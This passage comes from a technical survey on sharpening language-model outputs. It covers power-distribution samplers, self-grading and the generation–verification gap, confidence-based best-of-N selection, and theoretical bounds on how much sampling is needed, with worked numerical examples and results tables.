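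Training failed on Qwen2.5-7B-Base because the power distribution favours short text, and the model collapsed into very short, useless responses. *Power-SMC* gained 7.5 points on MATH500 with the same model, and Talwar and colleagues say it avoided this problem because it did not converge. The instruction-tuned models had already learned roughly how long an answer should be, which seems to have prevented this collapse.

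They also measured pass@k for the instruction-tuned Qwen model on MATH500. Stronger sharpening lowered it, as expected when responses become more alike. But at α = 1.5, pass@k at large k was higher than the original model's, so mild sharpening may bring out solutions that the model could already write but rarely did. *Power-SMC* did poorly in the same comparison, but its k responses all came from one population of related particles, so its score is weak evidence of how k separate runs would perform.

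### How much the experiment settles

In Talwar and colleagues' GPQA results, Power-RLOO scored higher than best-of-N with average log-probability, although their text says the reverse. The scores were 41.0% against 36.5% for the instruction-tuned Qwen model and 29.2% against 28.7% for Phi, and there is no Power-RLOO score for the base model. The Qwen gap is the strongest sign in the paper that the target distribution itself has some value, and it fits poorly with the conclusion that selection explains the improvements.

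The evidence either way is limited. Power-RLOO has four scores, from two models on two tests, and all runs used a single random seed. The paper does not name the training questions, so it is hard to tell how well the gains carry over to new ones.

Responses were also limited to 1,564 tokens, about half of what Karan and Du allowed. A response that reaches the limit before giving its answer counts as wrong. If training made the model more concise, some of its gain could come from finishing in time rather than from better reasoning.

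Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues got more consistent results with on-policy power distillation, which trains a model on a particle sampler's output. They report gains across model families and sizes, of up to 23.0 points on MATH500 over the same model before distillation at the same temperature. For one model that had already been through reinforcement learning with verified rewards, lowering the temperature gave no improvement, but distillation added 4.4 points on MATH500.

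These gains are hard to reconcile with the view that training toward the power distribution helps only certain models. But an approximate sampler generated the training responses using a limited number of candidates. The models may have learned the sampler's tendency to select likely text, along with any protection its errors give against very short answers.

### The use of a sampler that misses

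Someone who wants a correct answer doesn't need an exact draw from any particular distribution. In Talwar and colleagues' own results, *Power-SMC* beat low temperature on MATH500 by 1.5 to 7.5 points for all three models, and scored best of any method for two of them. For the base model, it was also far more useful than trying to match the target closely.

Ahmadi and colleagues' results are more mixed. *Power-SMC* beat low temperature in nine of their 15 combinations, tied in one and lost in five. Four of the five losses came from Qwen3-4B, a model already trained to reason at length. One of the wins looks suspect, because low temperature solved only 7.9% of HumanEval problems with Qwen2.5-7B, against 28.0% for plain sampling. A fault in extracting or grading the code could easily produce such a low score.

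Missing the power distribution matters more to people who treat the samples as exact draws from it. They cannot assume that changing α from 2 to 4 sharpens the output by the amount in the formula, or that 64 particles from one run are independent samples. Yang and colleagues show that even the exact power distribution can make a majority vote less accurate while putting more probability on correct responses.

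## Can a model improve its answers by grading them itself?

The samplers described so far score a response by its probability. A program can also show the model a finished response, ask whether it is correct, and use the verdict to decide which responses to keep. This form of sharpening helps only if the verdicts distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

For some problems, there is good reason to expect self-grading to help, because checking an answer is easier than finding one. Someone who doesn't know how to solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 can still check the answers 2 and 3 by substituting them into the equation. Solving a large sudoku may require searching through a huge number of grids, but anyone can check a completed grid by reading its rows, columns and boxes. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish this computational advantage from a factual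 one, which people experience when they can pick a name from a list but can't recall it unaided. To judge whether a fact is correct, a model only has to choose between two words, whereas to produce the answer itself it has to write it token by token, choosing from its whole vocabulary.

### Likelihoods and verdicts as weights

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, describe self-grading as a change of weights. Let û(x, y) be the model's grade for response y to prompt x, and let w be a rule that turns grades into weights of zero or more. The reweighted distribution is

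p_w(y | x) = p(y | x) × w(û(x, y)) / Σ_y′ p(y′ | x) × w(û(x, y′)).

Ranking by likelihood is one case of this. If the grade is log p(y | x) and the weight is w(s) = exp(s/β), the result is the power distribution. Another case is asking the model for a verdict. If the grade is 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", and the weight equals the grade, rejected responses get zero probability and the probabilities of the rest are rescaled to sum to 1. A program can sample from that distribution by drawing responses until the model accepts one.

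Unlike the likelihood, a verdict requires another run of the model, often with its own written reasoning, and may be reversed if the model grades the same solution again. But the model has the whole solution as input when it grades, including the final answer, so it can work backwards from that answer, which it couldn't do while writing.

### The generation–verification gap

The generation–verification gap is the improvement in accuracy that this reweighting brings. With J for average accuracy, Song and colleagues define it as

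gap = J(p_w) − J(p).

Suppose the model answers the question about the discounted shirt correctly 40% of the time. As a grader, it accepts 80% of the correct answers (its true-positive rate) and 30% of the wrong ones (its false-positive rate). Out of 100 responses, it accepts 32 of the 40 correct ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 50 accepted responses, 32 are correct, so accuracy rises from 40% to 64% and the gap is 24 points.

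In general, if the model's accuracy is a, its true-positive rate t and its false-positive rate f, then

gap = a(1 − a)(t − f) / (at + (1 − a)f).

The gap is positive whenever t is larger than f, however lenient or strict the grader is. A grader that accepts everything has a gap of zero, but if the model is right 90% of the time, so is the grader. For this reason, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) advises against judging a grader by its accuracy. The paper uses the same gap, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the original accuracy, and calls it verifier gain. Across 144 pairings of 12 models, verifier gain predicted how much accuracy improved from resampling until the grader accepted a response, and the predictions were better with up to ten attempts than with up to three.

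Pooling questions can inflate the estimate. Suppose the model always gets half the questions on a test right and the other half wrong. With the same grader, 73% of the accepted responses would be correct, but filtering could not turn any wrong answer into a right one. Song and colleagues avoid this inflation by reweighting the responses to each question separately.

Another measure, the relative gap, divides each question's improvement by the largest improvement possible. In the shirt example that is 0.24/0.60, or 40%. A model that is 99% accurate can gain only one percentage point, and its few mistakes are probably subtle, so its absolute gap would be small even if it grades well.

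### What the models of 2024 could do

Song and colleagues measured the gap for base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, all now several generations old. They drew 128 responses to each question and one grade for each response, in several ways:

- Multiple choice. The model sees the labels "Correct" and "Incorrect", and the grade is the probability of "Correct" out of the two. The program keeps responses above a fixed grade, or the best-graded fraction for each question.
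- Written reasoning. The model explains its judgement first, then gives either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 1 to 10.
- Tournament. The model compares responses in pairs and the winners go on to the next round.

The table shows some results on GSM8K, in percentage points of accuracy gained. Here multiple choice keeps roughly the top fifth of responses, scoring keeps those rated at least 8 out of 10, and the tournament lasts five rounds.

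| Model | Accuracy before | Multiple choice | Score of 8 or more | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3 | −1.4 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2 | +7.4 | +1.8 | +3.6 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9 | −5.6 | +1.7 | +3.2 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6 | +4.8 | +2.5 | +6.4 |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7 | +2.4 | +2.1 | +2.2 |
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6 | +2.2 | +0.3 | +1.0 |

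Most gains were modest. Multiple-choice grading gave some of the largest, but it was erratic and made the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 clearly worse. Grading with written reasoning gave smaller gains, but it improved every medium-sized and large model. Because the methods often disagreed about which responses were good, Song and colleagues tried keeping only the responses that passed all of them except the tournament. For Qwen-2 72B, this raised the gap to 3.7 points, from 2.5 with the best single method.

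They conclude that small models cannot improve themselves, naming Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B as having no positive gap under nearly all methods. Their results support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. The other two had small positive gaps under seven of the eight variants tested. They report the same failure in two older model families, Pythia and OPT, so grading may well require some minimum skill, but the threshold is less clear than they suggest.

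The best-known finding is that the relative gap rises with the computation used to train the model. With the 1-to-10 score, it rose from about zero for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 15% for the largest, although it was slightly higher for the 4-billion-parameter model than for the 7-billion one. Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute. The absolute gap stayed at about 2 points from 4 billion parameters upward, but larger models made fewer mistakes, so those 2 points were a larger share of the remaining errors. Models trained to follow instructions did not show the trend reliably.

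Self-grading brought almost no improvement on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Qwen-2 models answered between 7% and 41% correctly depending on their size, and grading changed these figures by less than a percentage point. For Qwen-1.5, it mostly lowered accuracy. Song and colleagues reason that a model that never learned a fact can't check it either.

Most models gained nothing from grading their own answers to four-by-four sudoku puzzles, even though checking a sudoku is far easier than solving one. Only the largest models improved, and they improved a lot, with Qwen-2 72B going from 8.8% to 25.8%. A check that is easy in principle therefore helps only if the model can carry it out. Song and colleagues suspect that most models had seen plenty of checked arithmetic in training but few checked sudokus.

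### Picking the likeliest of fifty

Huang and colleagues tested the log-probability of the whole response as a grade. For each question, they drew 50 responses at temperature 1 and returned the most probable one. They tested seven models, including OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and four from Microsoft's Phi family. The six tasks were GSM8K, harder competition math problems, true-or-false logic puzzles, and college multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

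The method beat a single random response for every combination of model and task. Greedy decoding was harder to beat. Every model improved on it for at least one task, and at least one model improved on it for every task, which is a fairly weak claim across 42 combinations. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 responses.

In every combination they examined, correct responses tended to be more probable than incorrect ones. For any probability cut-off, a correct response was at least as likely as an incorrect one to lie above it. Grading by likelihood needs this property to work on average, but the grades can still be wrong on many individual questions.

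Accuracy sometimes fell as the number of responses grew. Huang and colleagues give two reasons. Llama-3.2-3B was so weak at some tasks that its probabilities carried little information about correctness. With gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on GSM8K, the most probable responses were short ones that skipped the reasoning.

Huang and colleagues also tried length-adjusted log-probability and majority voting as self-rewards, and both generally improved on greedy decoding by more than plain log-probability did. They add that at least one of the 50 responses was nearly always correct, so better grading might improve the results further. This is weak evidence for the multiple-choice and true-or-false tasks, though, because 50 random guesses among four options would almost certainly include the right one.

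### Measuring confidence without asking

A grade can also come from how sure the model was at each step. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, measure how far each next-token distribution is from uniform, where every token in the vocabulary would be equally likely. For a response of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens,

self-certainty = −(1 / nV) × Σ_i Σ_j log( V × p(j | x, y_<i) ),

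where i runs over the positions in the response, j over the vocabulary, and y_<i is the text before position i. A uniform distribution scores zero. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.51, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 score 1.61.

Self-certainty at each position does not depend on which token the program drew. With two possible tokens at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the log-probability is −0.11 if the program draws the likely token and −2.30 if it draws the other, while self-certainty is 0.51 either way. Kang and colleagues found that average log-probability tended to favour long responses and ones that never reached an answer, often because the text had started repeating itself. Self-certainty was nearly unaffected by length, and its results kept improving as the number of responses grew to 64.

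The tests mainly used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 64 responses per question, or 32 for LiveBench-Math, a newer mathematics test. In CRUXEval-O, the model has to give the output of short programs.

| Test | One response | Highest self-certainty | Majority vote | Rank-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.08 | 88.90 | 90.99 | 90.95 |
| MATH | 49.09 | 56.70 | 63.40 | 64.10 |
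| LiveBench-Math | 17.66 | 22.01 | 26.25 | 26.69 |
| CRUXEval-O | 42.93 | 45.83 | 50.42 | 50.85 |

Picking the most confident response is much better than picking a random one but clearly worse than a majority vote. The method in the last column combines confidence with voting. It ranks the N responses by self-certainty and gives the vote of the response at rank r a weight of (N − r + 1)^p. With five responses and p = 1, the weights are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the two most confident responses agree on one answer and the other three agree on another, the first answer wins by 9 to 6, although it would lose an ordinary vote.

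That refinement added 0.7 points on MATH and nothing on GSM8K. The best p also changed with the number of responses, and Kang and colleagues recommend tuning it on labelled questions. The case for self-certainty is stronger for code, where an ordinary vote is useless and self-certainty beat greedy decoding for both models they tried.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, got larger gains by discarding most of the votes. Average confidence over a long response can hide a short stretch where the reasoning broke down, so one version of their method, DeepConf, measures confidence only over the last 2,048 tokens. It then keeps the most confident 10% of responses and takes a confidence-weighted vote among them. They generated 512 responses per question with recent reasoning models. HMMT in the table is a mathematics tournament run by Harvard and MIT students, and DeepSeek-8B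 is a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Test | One response | Majority vote | Most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 83.9 |
| | GPQA Diamond | 62.8 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 71.7 | 80.1 | 80.2 |
| | HMMT 2025 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 99.9 |
| | HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

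Across 14 combinations of model and test, this filter beat a plain majority vote in 11 and lost in three. The 14-point gain for DeepSeek-8B is large, but the contest has only 30 problems, so it amounts to about four of them. Fu and colleagues averaged over 64 repetitions, but all of them used the same problems and the same pool of responses, so the averaging doesn't make up for the small number of problems. Keeping 90% of the responses was safer but helped less, lowering scores by at most one point and raising them by at most 3.2.

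Weighting votes by confidence without discarding any made almost no difference. The benefit comes from filtering out low-confidence responses, which is also risky because, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, the few that remain can all confidently make the same mistake.

DeepConf can also save computation. It completes 16 responses, uses them to set a confidence threshold, and cuts off any later response whose confidence falls below it. This reduced the number of tokens by up to 84.7% compared with letting every response finish. The saving matters because majority voting can take many tokens. Raising Qwen3-8B from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025 this way took 511 extra responses per question and 100 million extra tokens. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (June 2026) still used DeepConf as its state-of-the-art baseline.

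### Grading each answer many times

A single grade is noisy, so one remedy is to have the model grade each answer several times. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) did this in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. They sampled 200 solutions to each problem, had the model grade each solution repeatedly, and averaged the grades. When several solutions scored within 0.05 of the top grade, the model compared them in pairs.

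| Test | One response | Majority vote of 200 | Highest grade of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 15 problems | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH, 500 problems | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math, 200 questions | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning, 140 questions | 63 | 75 | 97 |

These counts of correct answers come from a single run, so the AIME figures are rough. The LiveBench gains over majority voting, of 17 and 22 questions, are less likely to be due to chance. They are also the best evidence that a model's judgment of its own answers can contain information that its most common answer does not.

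Grading can identify a correct answer that a majority vote would miss. One AIME problem asked for the number of triples of whole numbers that satisfy two equations. The correct answer is 601, but only one of the model's 200 solutions gave it, while 124 gave the answer 1. A majority vote would therefore choose 1, and any method that sharpens the distribution over final answers would make 601 even less likely. But the solution that gave 601 received an average grade of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the next highest-graded answer and 0.36 for the answer 1.

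For questions with at least one correct solution in the pool, Zhao and colleagues were surprised to find that the model chose more accurately when there were more candidates. A larger pool contains more wrong solutions to reject. Accuracy still rose, apparently because a larger pool is also more likely to contain a correct solution written carefully enough for the model to recognise.

Repeated self-grading takes a lot of computation. One analysis of scaling used 50 verdicts on each of 200 solutions, or 10,000 verdicts per question. This repetition only removes noise. Suppose the model accepts a certain correct solution 60% of the time and a certain wrong one 40% of the time. Choosing between them with one verdict on each, and a coin toss to break ties, gives the correct solution 60% of the time. Choosing the one with the higher average over 50 verdicts gives the correct solution about 98%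 of the time. If the percentages were reversed, the same method would give the wrong solution about 98% of the time.

### Newer models gain less from their own verdicts

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine tests, comparing self-grading with grading other models from the same family or from different families. Self-grading gave the smallest gains, and more accurate models did not gain more. These results conflict with the earlier trend from Song and colleagues, which would suggest that today's models are excellent judges of their own work. The gain from self-grading was minimal for Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models, both trained to reason at length, while the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models still gained something.

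Lu and colleagues suggest that the gap is small in reasoning models because they already check their answers as they write them. They searched responses for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's responses and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Such phrases don't prove that the checks were any good, but the explanation is plausible, and it means that a small gap isn't necessarily a bad sign. Reasoning training raised the accuracy of Qwen3 models by 35.4 points on average, far more than any filter did in Song and colleagues' GSM8K experiments.

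However, a shortage of easy corrections isn't the whole explanation. Reasoning training also raised the rate at which both Qwen families accepted their own wrong answers, which such a shortage would not necessarily cause.

These results are hard to compare with those of Zhao and colleagues. Gemini 1.5 Pro did not have the long reasoning training that Qwen3 had, and Lu and colleagues drew only one verdict per response, so they didn't test whether drawing 50 would restore the gain. DeepConf did improve on majority voting for some reasoning models, raising Qwen3-32B's score on AIME 2024 from 85.3% to 89.4%. Token probabilities may therefore still hold some information when explicit verdicts no longer help.

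### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Newer work also complicates the null result on factual questions. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on sentences that stated them. They then asked each model to produce each fact, confirm it, and reject a false version. The models learned to judge the facts before they could produce them. After further training on unrelated material, their ability to produce the facts collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined slowly and levelled off at a higher level.

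The size of the gap between recognising and recalling a fact therefore depends on how often the fact occurred in training. A model can do neither with too little exposure and both with enough, so the gap appears in between. Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time, and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. At these rates, if the model were shown the correct score and a false one, it would accept only the correct one in about 70% of cases and only the false one in 2.4%.

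With those rates, the formula for the gap gives an increase in accuracy from 50% to 87%. That would be too optimistic for self-grading, because the researchers made up the false scores in the experiment, while a model's own mistakes are the false answers it finds most plausible. Davidson and colleagues also did not test best-of-N selection. Models could therefore recognise facts they can't recall and still gain little from grading their own answers, as Song and colleagues found.

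When further training replaced a fact with a new version, the models made a different kind of error. They produced only the new answer but accepted both the old and new ones as correct, so grading their own answers can't filter out the outdated ones. More reasoning effort did not close the gap on facts either, and it made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements.

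### When the grader makes the same mistake

The main objection to self-grading is that the same model writes and grades the answers. Suppose a model has learned to undo a 20% discount by adding 20%. It will often answer $48 to the question about the shirt, and it will approve that answer when it checks it by the same rule. If it accepts 80% of its wrong answers to this question and 30% of its correct ones, filtering lowers its accuracy from 40% to 20%. The average gap over many questions can be positive even if the gap is negative for questions like this one.

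Lu and colleagues found that a grader accepted wrong answers more often when its own solutions were more similar to the writer's. They measured similarity using numerical representations of the text. For graders from a different model family than the writer, the gain from grading also shrank as similarity rose. Song and colleagues found that graders were lenient in general. When asked for a score from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often.

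Self-correction, where a model criticises and rewrites its answer, has a poor reputation for related reasons. Lu and colleagues cite several sceptical papers, including *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024). Zhao and colleagues cite work showing that models often miss an error when asked to look for one, but can identify it once told where it is. Selection is less vulnerable to this weakness than rewriting, because a rewrite can replace a correct answer with a new mistake, while selection can only choose among answers the model has already given.

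Zhao and colleagues use the same finding to defend self-grading. If two solutions disagree, an error is likely where they diverge, so showing the grader both can help it find the error. They also have the model rewrite a solution as a formal proof before grading it, because loose reasoning is harder to check. Neither step needs outside information, and both let the model approach the problem differently the second time. The objection is strongest where no different approach exists. Lu and colleagues found larger gains in mathematics, sudoku and logic puzzles than in questions about science or general knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

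The most effective remedy in their study was a grader from another model family, especially a strong reasoning model. Using a second model is no longer sharpening, and its errors aren't fully independent of the first model's. On questions about share prices, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each right more than 90% of the time, but Davidson and colleagues found that both got the same question wrong more than twice as often as chance would predict.

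## How much computation does sharpening need in theory?

The amount of computation sharpening needs depends on how rarely the base model generates the desired response, no matter how good the grader is. Huang and colleagues showed this using log-probability as the self-reward. Their theorems concern finding the response with the highest probability under the model, whether or not it is correct.

### Counting draws

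Huang and colleagues measure computation in what they call the sample-and-evaluate framework. An algorithm receives n random prompts, draws N responses to each from the base model, and gets the probability of every response it drew. It has no other access to the model. The measure of computation is the total number of draws, m = n × N, which is a lower bound on running time because every draw takes time.

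Write y*(x) for the most probable response to prompt x. A model p̂ is (ε, δ)-sharpened if

p̂(y*(x) | x) ≥ 1 − δ for all but a fraction ε of prompts.

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the sharpened model must give the base model's most likely response at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts.

For a single prompt, best-of-N returns the highest-scoring response, y*, if it is among the N draws. If y* has probability q, all N draws miss it with probability (1 − q)^N, which is at most e^(−qN). Taking N = ln 20 / q, or about 3/q, is enough to keep that probability below 5%. A response with probability 0.02 therefore needs about 150 draws, while 16 draws would find it only 28% of the time.

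Long responses can be far less probable than that. The table shows how the probability of a 600-token response falls as the average negative log-probability per token rises. An average of 0.1 nats corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.90.

| Nats per token | Probability of the response | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 1,200 |
| 0.02 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 490,000 |
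| 0.05 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| 0.1 | 9 × 10⁻²⁷ (e⁻⁶⁰) | 3 × 10²⁶ |

At a million responses per second, the last row would take about ten trillion years.

The value of q is unknown in advance, but a program can use the responses drawn so far to determine when to stop. In a variant that Huang and colleagues analyse, it stops once the number of draws reaches ln(2/δ) divided by the highest probability among those responses. With δ = 0.1, that is again about 3 divided by the highest probability. If the most probable response so far has probability 0.02, the program stops at 150 draws, by which point it would very likely have drawn any more probable response. If the highest probability is 0.5, it stops after six draws.

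### The coverage coefficient and the lower bound

To describe a whole set of prompts, Huang and colleagues define the coverage coefficient,

C = average over prompts x of 1 / p(y*(x) | x).

A few bad prompts can dominate this average. If the most probable response has probability 0.5 on 99 prompts and one in a million on the hundredth, C is about 10,000. In the worst case, C is as large as the number of possible responses, which grows exponentially with response length.

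They prove that for any C and ε there is a family Π of models, each with a coverage coefficient of at most about C, that is hard to sharpen. Any algorithm in the framework that works on every model in the family, giving y* more than half the probability on all but a fraction ε of prompts on average, must make at least

m ≳ C × log|Π| / (ε² × (1 + log(C/ε)))

draws. Here |Π| is the number of models in the family and ≳ leaves out a constant factor. In words, the number of draws grows at least in proportion to the coverage coefficient.

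In the proof's construction, most prompts have only one possible response. The rest, a share proportional to ε, are hard prompts with M possible responses each, where M is about C/ε. For each hard prompt, one response is about twice as probable as any other, and the algorithm starts with no information about which one it is. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves a lower bound with a similar construction and calls the list of these more probable responses a "secret key".

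In this framework, an algorithm can learn a response's probability only by drawing that response. Until it draws the favoured response, the probabilities it has seen don't help it tell which of the undrawn responses is favoured. It therefore needs a number of draws proportional to M on each hard prompt, so every method in the framework depends on coverage. Because N is the same for every prompt, the algorithm also makes many of its draws on easy prompts. If N can vary, the ε² in the bound becomes ε.

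The factor log|Π| appears because the theorem covers learning a model that works across many prompts. Sharpening a single answer requires only the search through M responses. For training, the bound is nearly tight in C and ε, since fine-tuning on best-of-N responses matches it up to logarithmic factors.

Coverage stops being the limit if the model has structure that an algorithm can exploit. Huang and colleagues give an example in which d known features of a response determine its probability, so the probabilities of some responses carry information about others. A training method that explores deliberately needs a number of draws polynomial in d, even where C is exponential in d. But the method requires access to the probability of any text, and it updates a model, so it is not training-free.

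### What access to individual tokens is worth

The Markov chain and particle samplers also have more access than the framework allows. They can restart from a chosen prefix and can read the probabilities of tokens they did not draw. Suppose a response involves 100 independent choices between two tokens, and the better one always has probability 0.55. The best response has probability 0.55¹⁰⁰, or about e⁻⁶⁰, the same as in the last row of the table. Best-of-N would need about e⁶⁰ samples to find it, while greedy decoding finds it in one pass by taking the more probable token each time.

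Zhou and colleagues found some evidence that this kind of access helps in practice. They compared their entropy-guided chain with best-of-N, choosing the best-of-N response with the highest average log-probability. Both methods used the same number of tokens, including those in the chain's rejected proposals. The chain was more accurate in all six combinations of model and test when best-of-N used ordinary samples, and in five of the six when best-of-N used low-temperature samples.

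But for some other models, even token-level access is not enough. One example is a model that writes 100 fair coin tosses, where one sequence leads to a fixed ending and every other sequence leads to 50 more tosses. At α = 4, the power distribution gives the special sequence all but about one part in 10¹⁵ of the probability. But the token probabilities in the first 100 tosses are the same for every sequence, so a chain or a set of particles can find the special one only by luck, with a chance of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ per full attempt.

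### When greedy decoding is enough

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable response, as in the first section's example, where that response had probability 0.4. Huang and colleagues prove that if a response has probability above one half, greedy decoding will find it. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, so every token is at least as probable as the whole response. Each token therefore also has probability above one half, which makes it the top choice at its step.

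The threshold of one half can't be lowered. Greedy decoding misses a response with probability 0.49 if a different first token has probability 0.51, even if that 0.51 is then split between two endings. Training therefore only has to raise the probability of y* slightly above one half for greedy decoding to return it. An unsharpened model will seldom give a long answer that much probability. For a 600-token answer, the typical token probability would have to be above 0.9988.

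Below one half, finding y* can be very hard even with all the model's weights. Huang and colleagues show this by building a model that encodes max-cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The model assigns each point to either group with equal probability, then writes two closing tokens, each with one value that becomes more probable as the division cuts more links. Its most probable text therefore gives a best division. A fast general method for finding that text would also solve max-cut quickly, and max-cut is NP-hard.

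This model has very poor coverage. With 100 points, even the best division has a probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If y* had a reasonable probability, best-of-N would find it and sharpening would no longer be hard. A model trained on human text has no obvious reason to encode such puzzles, although a user could ask it to solve one.

### Easier targets

Most people don't need the single most probable response. Huang and colleagues also analyse approximate sharpening, which accepts any response whose probability is at least (1 − γ) times the highest probability. The formula for N stays the same, but q is now the total probability of all acceptable responses.

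Suppose an explanation has twenty places where the model chooses between two synonyms with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49. The most likely wording has a probability of only 1.4 in a million, so finding it takes about two million draws. With γ = 1/2, more than 99.9% of wordings drawn at random are acceptable, so one draw is nearly always enough.

This relaxation helps only when responses are nearly tied. Replacing one token of probability 0.9 with one of probability 0.1 rules a response out, because it makes the response one-ninth as probable, other things being equal. In one remark, Huang and colleagues describe the tolerance in terms of log-probabilities, which would admit many more long responses, but their proofs use the ratio of probabilities.

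Sampling from the power distribution at α = 4 is also a much weaker goal than finding y*. In the example with 100 independent choices, it raises the probability of the better token from 0.55 to 0.69, which leaves the best response with a probability of about e⁻³⁷. Raising that probability above one half would take an exponent of about 25. The lower bound for finding y* therefore does not apply directly to a power sampler.

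Even so, drawing exactly from the power distribution would take a lot of computation if a program could only draw whole responses. One simple method draws from the base model and keeps each response with probability (p(y | x) / p(y* | x))^(α−1). In the same example, it would keep about one response in eight billion, and it would require the probability of y* beforehand.

The number of responses needed to find the most probable final answer doesn't depend on the length of the reasoning, because every response that reaches an answer counts toward it. In the first shirt example, with $50 at 0.40 and $48 at 0.30, a vote needs about 190 responses to put $50 ahead of $48 with 95% probability, even if no two responses share a sentence. The drawback is that a program can read a text's probability from a single draw but has to estimate an answer's probability by counting. Halving the gap between the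 two leading answers roughly quadruples the number of responses needed.

### Why a Markov chain can be slow

Mixing time, the number of steps a Markov chain needs to get near its target distribution, depends on how easily the chain moves between different kinds of good response. Karan and Du do not prove a bound on the mixing time of their block-by-block sampler.

In the earlier example of a 679-token solution, the model chooses between two proof strategies at the 20th token. Suppose both can lead to good proofs. To switch strategies, the sampler has to cut within the first 20 tokens, which happens 3% of the time with uniform cuts, and then choose the other strategy, which might happen half the time. It then writes about 660 new tokens in one pass, and the acceptance rule compares this first draft with an ending that the chain may have improved over many steps.

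If the new draft contains three more even splits between two tokens than the old one, and proposals use temperature 1/α, each split multiplies the chance of acceptance by 2^(1−α). The expected wait for a switch is then:

| Exponent α | Chance of accepting the draft | Steps before a switch, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 8 | 540 |
| 4 | 1 in 512 | 35,000 |
| 8 | 1 in 2.1 million | 140 million |

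The chain could improve the new proof later, but it must first accept the rough version, which is less likely at a higher α. These waits are somewhat overestimated, because an occasional draft would have no extra splits. Talwar and colleagues saw the same trend, with chains staying longer at the same text as α rose.

Proofs for a related kind of chain show the same dependence on temperature. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in a missing token from the text on both sides. The chain picks a position at random, redraws that token given all the others, and repeats. For each token, add up the largest changes that altering each other token could make to its distribution, and let c be the highest total for any token. If c is below 1, the mixing time for n tokens is at most

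(n / (1 − c)) × (ln n + ln(1/ε)),

where ε is now the allowed distance from the target, meaning the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any set of texts. For 600 tokens, with c = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, this is about 11,300 redraws, or 19 per token. High temperatures can satisfy this condition. At low temperatures, the paper proves that there is a regime where mixing takes exponential time. Neither result carries over to power sampling, which redraws whole endings and has a different target, but raising α makes a distribution more peaked in much the way that lowering the temperature does here.

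### Bounds for power sampling, and whether real models meet their assumptions

Zhou and colleagues do prove a bound for a chain that targets the power distribution. In their branching-tree model, every complete path has T tokens and k points where the text can branch, the first of them at token b. Leaving out constant factors, the mixing time is

- at most e^(2η) × k × log(1/ε) with cuts where entropy rises
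- at least T/b with uniform cuts, if b is in the first half of the response.

The second bound comes from how many steps it takes to get an early enough cut. With T = 679 and b = 20, a 95% chance of at least one cut at or before the first branch takes about 100 steps.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. The power distribution must give every path nearly the same probability, within a factor of e^η of a uniform distribution, and the proposals must not underweight any path by more than that factor. Entropy must rise by the same amount at every branch and nowhere else, and the options at a branch must lead to identical subtrees. The theorem also treats the response as a single block, unlike the samplers people run.

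Real models meet the assumption about entropy only loosely. In Zhou and colleagues' rewriting test, 63% of the final answers in each set of 16 were distinct when the rewrites began at large increases in entropy. The figure was still 47% when they began at very small increases, partly because any rewrite also passes through later branches.

The assumption of near-equal probabilities is much harder to defend. If two 600-token responses differ by 5 nats under the base model, which is a small difference at that length, they differ by 20 under the power distribution with α = 4. Then η must be at least 10, and the factor e^(2η) is at least 485 million. Zhou and colleagues chose near-equality because they regard it as the hard case. They say the chain would quickly land on a path that held nearly all the probability, but the coin-toss model above is a counterexample.

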